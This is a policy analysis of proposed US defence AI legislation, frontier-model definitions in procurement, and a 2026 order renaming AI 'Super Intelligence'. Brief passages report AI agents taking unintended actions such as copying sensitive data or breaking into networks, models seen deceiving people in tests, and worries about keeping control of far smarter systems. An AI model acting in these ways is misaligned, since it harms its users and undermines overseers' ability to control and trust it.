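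The clause also requires a covered contractor to report incidents involving any AI that it develops, trains, hosts or provides, not just the designated model. If the secretary designated one OpenAI model, OpenAI would also have to report the theft of another of its models' weights, even if the Pentagon had never used that model. Moonshot would have no duties under the clause because it has no contract.

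Reports go first to the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Emil Michael held during the dispute with Anthropic. They must cover what happened, whether anyone accessed the weights or training data, and how the incident could affect the department. The secretary passes them to offices including the NSA's AI Security Center and Cyber Command, and must notify the armed services committees within seven days of receiving a report. Congress would so learn of stolen weights within about ten days of the company's discovery, and of worrying behaviour within about two weeks.

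New contracts need the clause from 30 days after the bill becomes law, but the secretary has 90 days to issue guidance on what to report, so contractors who sign early could spend two months guessing what counts as "material". The bill also sets no deadline for designating the first model. If the secretary designated none, there would be no covered contractors and no reports under the clause.

Gillibrand's rules on use are much stricter, and they do apply to the drone. The bill would ban autonomous weapons with a few exceptions, such as supervised systems that defend a base against incoming missiles. A drone that finds and attacks a truck by itself would need a joint resolution of Congress naming the system and its mission, and the permission would lapse after three years. If an operator chose the truck, the drone would count as semi-autonomous and be allowed once the secretary had certified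 its testing and legal review. Other provisions restrict AI analysis of people in the United States. Together, the weapons and analysis rules would write into law limits close to the two Anthropic had tried to keep in its contract.

### The 2027 defence act in three versions

Most bills like Gillibrand's never pass on their own, so members try to add their proposals to the NDAA, which Congress passes every year. The previous year's act, for fiscal year 2026, defines what it covers differently from one provision to the next.

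For the assessments due by January 2028, that act defines a "major" AI system as one with at least 500 users in the department each year, which an auditor can check by counting accounts. It excludes systems used only for research or testing. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that the most powerful systems may have few users, and the exclusions may cover the department's own frontier AI work. For example, a model reserved for 40 cyber specialists would not count as major, even if it were much more capable than a chatbot that qualified with 1,000 users.

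The same act does not define "frontier", although its AI Futures Steering Committee must study frontier models, among other technologies, according to DefenseScoop (2025). A lack of resources has held the committee back more than the missing definition has. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and by 30 June 2026, three months after the deadline, there was no public sign that the department had set it up.

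Three versions of the act for fiscal year 2027 show what each set of drafters chose to regulate. The House version below is the part that the subcommittee on cyber and innovation wrote.

| Version | Terms in section titles and summaries | Relevant provisions |
|---|---|---|
| House subcommittee, May 2026 | "Artificial intelligence systems", "covered" AI incidents | Incident reporting, fast deployment of models, an update of Directive 3000.09 |
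| Senate committee, June 2026 | "Large artificial intelligence contractors", "covered artificial intelligence models" | Insider threats, competition, biosecurity, AI agents, human oversight of force |
| Negotiated text, December 2026 (procurement and research titles) | "Artificial intelligence systems", "autonomous capabilities" | A pilot on data security for AI, requirements for uncrewed vessels |

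None of these titles or summaries uses "frontier". In the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, section 1501 would set up a programme to report and fix AI incidents in the defence department. Coverage depends on where the AI is used, so a fault in a drone's model could qualify. Section 1512 would create a framework for "rapid" and secure deployment of models on the department's shared platforms, and its summary doesn't limit this to the newest or strongest models.

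Section 1513 would have the department update Directive 3000.09 and related policies. Besides weapons, the section covers AI that recommends or "materially" influences decisions about using force. Claude Fable 5.2 would fall under such a policy if it suggested targets to a commander. The subcommittee's text dates from 21 May, so House members were asking for an update two weeks before Trump ordered one.

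The Senate committee's bill came out on 15 June. Its AI sections, listed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), include one on "insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large artificial intelligence contractors". The section resembles part of Gillibrand's bill, but its title refers to large contractors, while hers refers to frontier ones. If the section defines "large" by revenue or contract value, a company could tell whether it qualifies without waiting for the secretary.

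Another section would set biosecurity conditions for buying "covered" AI models. A bill that uses the term "covered" usually supplies its own definition, which might rest on size, training data or tests. Other sections deal with supplier competition and with adding alternative models to the department's generative AI platform. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) highlights the weapons provisions, which also concern what a system does.

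The negotiated text is dated 8 December and had not become law by 9 December. Negotiators combine, drop and renumber provisions, so the June bill is only a guide to where a clause came from. For example, the Senate committee's section 231, on assessing quantum computing programmes, became section 229. In the procurement and research titles of the U.S. House of Representatives text, one section covers testing automated data security for AI systems and several concern drones. The word "emerging" still appears in those titles, in a section on food technology for military rations.

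The wording of these bills seems sensible for most of what they do. A rule on incident reports or human oversight needs to identify a system, a contractor or a decision, and how the model ranks against others adds little. A bill needs to define "frontier" only when someone has to prove that a particular model qualifies.

### A contracting officer's file

Suppose an Army office has money set aside for "frontier AI" and wants a model to answer questions about vehicle repairs. On 20 November 2026 its contracting officer has three bids. Two are for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, with 62 and 61 points on the Artificial Analysis index. The third comes from a start-up whose smaller model scores 44 but has extra training on repair manuals. The officer has to record why the purchase counts as frontier, and none of the obvious authorities settles it:

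| Authority | What it offers | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11 | "Most advanced AI models" | No definition |
| NSM-25 | Performance near the cutting edge | Rescinded in June |
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA director's designation | Classified test, and it measures hacking |
| Hegseth's January strategy | Use within 30 days of public release | Shows that a model is new, not that it is strong |
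| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Relies on the developer's figures, and an old model stays above the line |

The officer could call all three "frontier AI solutions", perhaps without objection. Although the memorandum gives bidders no rights, ordinary procurement law lets a losing bidder protest to the Government Accountability Office, which looks at whether the agency followed the criteria it announced. If the invitation to bid used only the word "frontier", the start-up could argue that it had no way to know the Army would reject a score of 44.

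The officer could more safely define the term in the invitation. It could require a score within five points of the leading model on a named version of the index, at a stated effort setting, on the day bids close. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65, so the cut-off is 60, and the two larger models qualify. The officer should also record that the leader isn't among the bids because the supply-chain designation keeps the Army from buying it in the ordinary way. An auditor could then repeat every step a year later.

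The definition might still lead to a bad purchase. Suppose the Army tests all three models on 200 real repair questions, and the start-up's model gets 180 right while the other two get about 165 each. The frontier rule would exclude the best model for the job. NSPM-11 directs agencies to choose AI that is "optimized" for its intended use, so the officer would have good grounds for asking to spend the money under a different label.

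If the office needs a general-purpose model for many tasks it can't yet list, the index is more useful. The contract should then specify what happens when the model falls behind newer ones. The Army could require the supplier to offer its newest model at the same price, and could repeat the repair test before each change of model.

### When a term can stay undefined

One argument for leaving terms undefined is that it lets governments act quickly. Trump could tell agencies to buy the most advanced models without first settling a debate about benchmarks. Basumallik and colleagues accepted that standards written into law may quickly become outdated and be hard to change, but still wanted Congress to give more guidance on vague terms such as "governance structures".

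The drawback is that an inspector auditing whether an agency had met the availability duty would have to accept almost any answer. This matters most in the termination clause, where a company can lose its contract because an official sees a "pattern of conduct". An agency might end one supplier's contract and grant another a waiver, even though both kept the same ability to switch off a model.

Designation solves part of this problem, because a contractor under Gillibrand's bill would know that it had to report once the secretary had designated its model. But the four grounds for designation are so broad that the secretary could use them to designate nearly every large model in use, or only those of one company. The secretary is also the customer, and may be in a contract dispute with a developer while deciding whether to designate its model.

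Designation under S. 4656 has fairly mild consequences, since it leads to reports and doesn't exclude anyone. But reporting costs money and exposes failures to a powerful customer, so companies have reason to care whether their competitors face the same duty. Basumallik and colleagues similarly want the department to apply procurement standards "uniformly and transparently, not reactively".

A fixed number treats bidders equally only in that they all face the same threshold. The threshold of 500 users is easy to audit but may exempt the systems that most need assessment. A cutoff score of 60 on an index, though just as clear, would have excluded the better repair assistant. Fixed definitions work when the number measures what the rule is meant to address, but officials often can't be sure that it does when they write the rule.

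Congress could leave the number out of the law and specify the procedure instead. It could require the secretary to publish the reasons for each designation, apply the same grounds to comparable models, hear the developer's objections and review the decision after a year. Classified reasons could go to the armed services committees. For purchases, Congress would only need to require officers to state the test, the version and the date before bids arrive. These requirements would delay an urgent purchase by a few days at most, and officials could still change the test for the next one.

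## "Super Intelligence" replaces "AI" in US documents, from September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Congress continued to use "artificial intelligence" in its defence bills. The order changed the name but kept the legal definition, so existing rules cover the same systems as before. But researchers already used "superintelligence" for something much narrower, which a bill in Congress would ban.

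### Which documents change

The order applies to official letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy documents and other material that isn't a statute, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The order applies only going forward, and agencies must follow it "to the maximum extent permitted by law".

| Document | Term |
|---|---|
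| New agency websites, letters, reports and guidance | SI |
| New invitations to bid | Probably SI, since Wiley expects agencies to switch |
| Statutes | AI, until Congress amends them |
| Regulations, contracts and grants already issued | AI |
| Earlier presidential documents, such as the June 2026 memorandum | AI |
| State laws and private technical standards | AI, unless their authors change them |

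In documents that agencies write themselves, the correct term usually depends on the date of issue. The Pentagon can keep "AI" in the 2023 text of its directive on autonomous weapons, for example, but it would have to use "SI" in the update that Trump ordered in June if it issued that update after 29 September.

*Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' EO, Industry Accord* (Edwards, 2026) describes another provision, under which the executive branch won't recognise the older terms where the order applies. It's unclear what this adds. The order addresses agencies, so a company can still offer the Army an "AI" model, and an officer who rejected the bid for using that term would have trouble defending the decision in a bid protest.

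### Why a spam filter now qualifies

Trump defined Super Intelligence as the "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), the broad definition that Congress wrote in 2020. The term therefore covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, but also an ordinary spam filter and a small model that guides a drone.

Borrowing the definition was a cautious choice, because agencies only have to replace a phrase. If Trump had written a new one, they would have had to work out which systems each policy newly covered or no longer covered.

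### The administration's reasons

Trump tried out the name at the United Nations on 22 September, saying that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" got 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes and that the order mentions no other consultation.

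The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The White House thinks it suggests tools that merely copy human thinking. In the order, Trump wrote that today's frontier systems go well beyond that and help people do things that used to be impossible, as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

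The change has some merit. The term "artificial intelligence" had critics from the start, including Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field who preferred "complex information processing". And a model that finds software flaws faster than people can repair them is doing more than imitating a programmer.

These reasons concern frontier systems, but the definition covers all AI, including spam filters. Trump could have reserved the new name for the strongest models, but his officials would then have needed a test to identify them. His June memorandum did not define "frontier", and the one test he had ordered was secret and measured hacking ability.

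### What "superintelligence" meant already

*How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a 1998 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave the usual definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the word widely known, and in it he pointed out that a chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays, because it beats people only at chess.

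By that standard the drone's model isn't superintelligent, even if it spots trucks faster than any soldier. Claude Fable 5.2 is a harder case because it is very strong in many fields. Its first place on the Artificial Analysis index doesn't show that it meets Bostrom's standard, since the index ranks models against one another rather than against the best people. It scored 79 percent on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments that people can solve, so it wasn't ahead of people in at least one kind of reasoning. The phrase "practically every field" doesn't specify how many such gaps a superintelligent system can have.

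AI companies mostly use "superintelligence" in Bostrom's sense, for something they expect to build. Giella found a few different definitions among developers, typically describing a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, recently warned that superintelligence was coming soon and doubted that people could keep control of systems "1000x smarter" than humans in every field. Companies sometimes use the word more loosely. In 2025 Microsoft wrote of "medical superintelligence", which is a contradiction by Bostrom's definition because medicine is a single field.

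A week before the order, Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described Trump's plan as a rebranding of AI "with an existing term of art". The only visible difference is that the industry usually writes "superintelligence" and Trump writes "Super Intelligence", and the two sound the same when spoken in a congressional hearing.

The change also leaves officials without a plain word for superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee, which Congress created to plan for AI more advanced than any that exists, must report by 31 January 2027. If its members want to discuss superintelligence in that sense, they will have to distinguish it from the AI the department already uses, which is now also called "Super Intelligence".

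### The definition due in November

Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose legislation with a federal definition of Super Intelligence. He had to consider whether the new definition should expand or replace the one in the 2020 act, to list the other statutes that would need changes, and to recommend further steps for the president.

No proposal seems to have appeared publicly by early December, and on 6 December Giella still described the borrowed definition as current. Kratsios may have delivered a proposal anyway, because the order tells him to submit it to the president but doesn't require him to publish it.

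Wiley expects the proposal to build on Kratsios's 23 September speech to the UN Security Council. In it, he promoted American SI technology, described US work on testing models, and argued against new international bodies that might hold back innovation. These policy positions give little idea of which systems he would count as SI.

The choice between expanding and replacing the existing definition could affect who qualifies for federal research funding. Wiley lists several laws that a new definition might affect, including the CHIPS and Science Act and the authorisations for AI research at the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" with a term limited to very capable systems, a laboratory working on small image-recognition models might no longer qualify for the programme that funds it. If Congress kept the old scope, nobody would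 lose funding, but the new definition would have no additional effect.

A replacement would also affect documents that use the 2020 definition, including Trump's memorandum of June 2026. Officials would have to decide whether the old or new wording applied to the memorandum. A similar question arose when Biden's 2024 memorandum remained in effect after the order that supplied its definitions had ended.

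### Renamed centres and mixed websites

Two of the bodies that test and secure advanced models had new names within three weeks. NSA (2026) announced joint guidance on 20 October from its "Super Intelligence Security Center", formerly the AI Security Center, and from the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The NIST center was previously the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so its initials changed from CAISI to CAISSI.

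The NSA and NIST already used "SI" for other things. At the NSA it stands for "special intelligence", a marking on classified documents that contain intercepted communications. At NIST it means the International System of Units, which includes the metre and the kilogram and which NIST maintains for the United States. Context will usually make the meaning clear, but an NSA report about super intelligence could use "SI" in both senses.

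The October guidance contains ten practices for handling "SI control incidents", in which an SI agent takes significant actions in the real world that its user didn't intend, such as copying sensitive data to another system or breaking into a network. These are problems with today's AI agents. But a reader who knows the technical meaning of "super intelligence" could easily think an "SI control incident" meant the escape of a machine more intelligent than all humans.

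An internal State Department cable extended the change beyond websites and reports to emails, speeches and official titles, but exempted legal language and historical records, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026).

Giella found that officials had mostly complied but some large agencies still used both terms. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative on the AI supply chain, calls it a flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science have "AI" in their names, including Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization, whose acronym, MAESTRO, uses the "A" from "AI".

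Some of this is probably slow editing, and a project name in an existing grant is arguably exempt. However, Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". The remark has no legal force, but a company that depends on federal contracts may avoid the term anyway.

### California and Congress keep the old word

The day after Trump signed his order, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed one under which state agencies will keep using "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". A developer that reports a safety incident to both California and a federal agency may therefore call it an AI incident in one report and an SI incident in the other.

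Congress doesn't have to follow the order either, since a president can't choose the words in a statute. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote in early December that "starting next year, Congress will not call artificial intelligence by the term SI". He would still use the term for a leading language model that had met, or nearly met, what he called "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu can't guarantee what Congress will do, but the negotiated defence bill of 8 December still uses "artificial intelligence systems" in its section titles.

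Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already unveiled a bill that uses "superintelligence" in something like Bostrom's sense. According to Roll Call, it would ban any AI that outthinks people in a range of fields, or that could wipe out humanity. A system could meet the second condition without being better than people at most things. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions.

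Sanders and Casar would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a model to the public. Casar said the pause wouldn't cover all AI systems.

The same system can count as super intelligence under one of these meanings and fall well short under another:

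| System | Trump's order | Bostrom's definition | Lieu's exception | Sanders and Casar's ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Yes | No | No | No |
| The drone's model | Yes | No | No | Probably not |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | No | Probably not | Possibly, as a precursor |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | Probably not | Arguable | Possibly, as a precursor |

The last column depends on how much deception or weapons knowledge the bill would allow. Developers have seen models deceive people in tests, so the ban on precursors, read strictly, could cover models that millions of people already use.

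### How the meanings could collide in law

If Congress passed both a definition from Kratsios that kept the present broad scope and the ban from Sanders and Casar, one law would cover "Super Intelligence" in every government office and the other would prohibit "superintelligence". A court wouldn't read the ban as covering spam filters, because statutes normally define their terms for their own purposes and judges try to avoid absurd results.

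Cross-references are riskier. If a later law imposed penalties on "super intelligence" without specifying which act's definition applied, a company could credibly argue for either definition. The safest remedy is to cite the definition's section number each time.

The proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence, which would enforce a ban on superintelligence, would belong to the executive branch, so Trump's order would apply to its guidance unless Congress or a president decided otherwise. Its staff would then have to use "Super Intelligence" for the AI that developers may release with approval and "superintelligence" for the systems they may never build.

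Lieu's usage could conflict with the ban in a different way, because he would apply "SI" to a real model that is only close to the threshold. If Congress told agencies to buy SI in that sense, and the ban on precursors covered the same models, one law would direct the government to buy models that another law forbade companies to make. Drafters could prevent this by stating in each act what a system must be able to do to be covered.

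None of this is imminent. Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI and would presumably veto the ban. But Sanders was still calling for one in December, and these drafting problems are much easier to fix before a bill passes.

### Two names in the talks with China

The new term appeared in diplomacy almost immediately. President Xi Jinping visited Washington in the week of Trump's speech to the United Nations, and the US government afterwards announced a dialogue with China on the technology and a channel for discussing incidents. Axios reported the announcement in September 2026 as an agreement on a "super intelligence" dialogue.

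The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In its account, China called the technology AI and said the two countries should keep it "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

Under Trump's definition, the American and Chinese terms mean the same thing, but translation could obscure this. The Chinese term for artificial intelligence is *rengong zhineng*. A literal translation of "super intelligence", *chaoji zhineng*, is also a term Chinese writers use for Bostrom's hypothetical machine. A translator who chose the literal version could turn an agreement about all AI into one about systems that may not exist yet.

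The meaning of "SI" could determine whether an agreement applies to the drone. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported this in November 2026 under a headline about "military SI". The commitment covers a small model that chooses which truck to attack if SI has its official American meaning, but not if it has the technical meaning. No written statement released after the talks contained the commitment, so there is no agreed text in either language to check.

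### What it means for contracts and standards

In Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, a privacy lawyer says the practical problem for companies is managing two vocabularies that may refer to the same systems in some settings but not all. Contracts, company policies and buyers' questionnaires for suppliers will mostly keep using "AI", while new federal documents use "SI".

A costly mistake is most likely in an invitation to bid. If the Army asks for "an SI solution for vehicle inspection" and doesn't define the term, the maker of a good small image-recognition model might assume that the Army wants a frontier system and not bid. US contract law has two rules for ambiguous terms, but neither helps a company that didn't bid. A bidder who sees an obvious ambiguity is supposed to ask about it before bids close, and courts tend to read a hidden ambiguity against the government, which wrote the document.

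Changes to existing contracts can also create ambiguity. A contract from 2025 might forbid the supplier to train "AI" on government data. If the agency then adds a task for an "SI" assistant, the supplier could claim that the restriction doesn't cover the assistant. That argument would probably fail under the order's definition, but the agency can rule it out with one sentence in the amendment.

Replacing "AI" with "SI" in a Pentagon document could change its meaning. The 2019 defence act has its own definition of AI, which includes sets of techniques such as machine learning as well as finished systems. Trump tied "SI" only to the 2020 definition, which covers systems. Changing the term in a policy based on the 2019 act would therefore formally switch the policy to the 2020 definition. A contract to develop a new training method, for example, might meet only the 2019 definition.

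Wiley warns that federal terms may diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes. NIST has announced that it is updating its communications to include the new term. Many companies use its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework alongside international standards that use "AI". If NIST changed the terms in its framework and the international bodies kept theirs, an auditor would need a table showing which requirements match. Anyone looking for every federal policy on AI since 2020 now also has to search for both terms and exclude results about SI units.

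This burden is small for any one document, and a clause stating that "SI" means artificial intelligence under 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) avoids most of it. But it adds up across thousands of contracts, and small suppliers without a legal department are the least likely to know that the clause is missing. If Congress adopts a different definition, agencies will also have to revisit every document that relied on the section 9401(3) definition.
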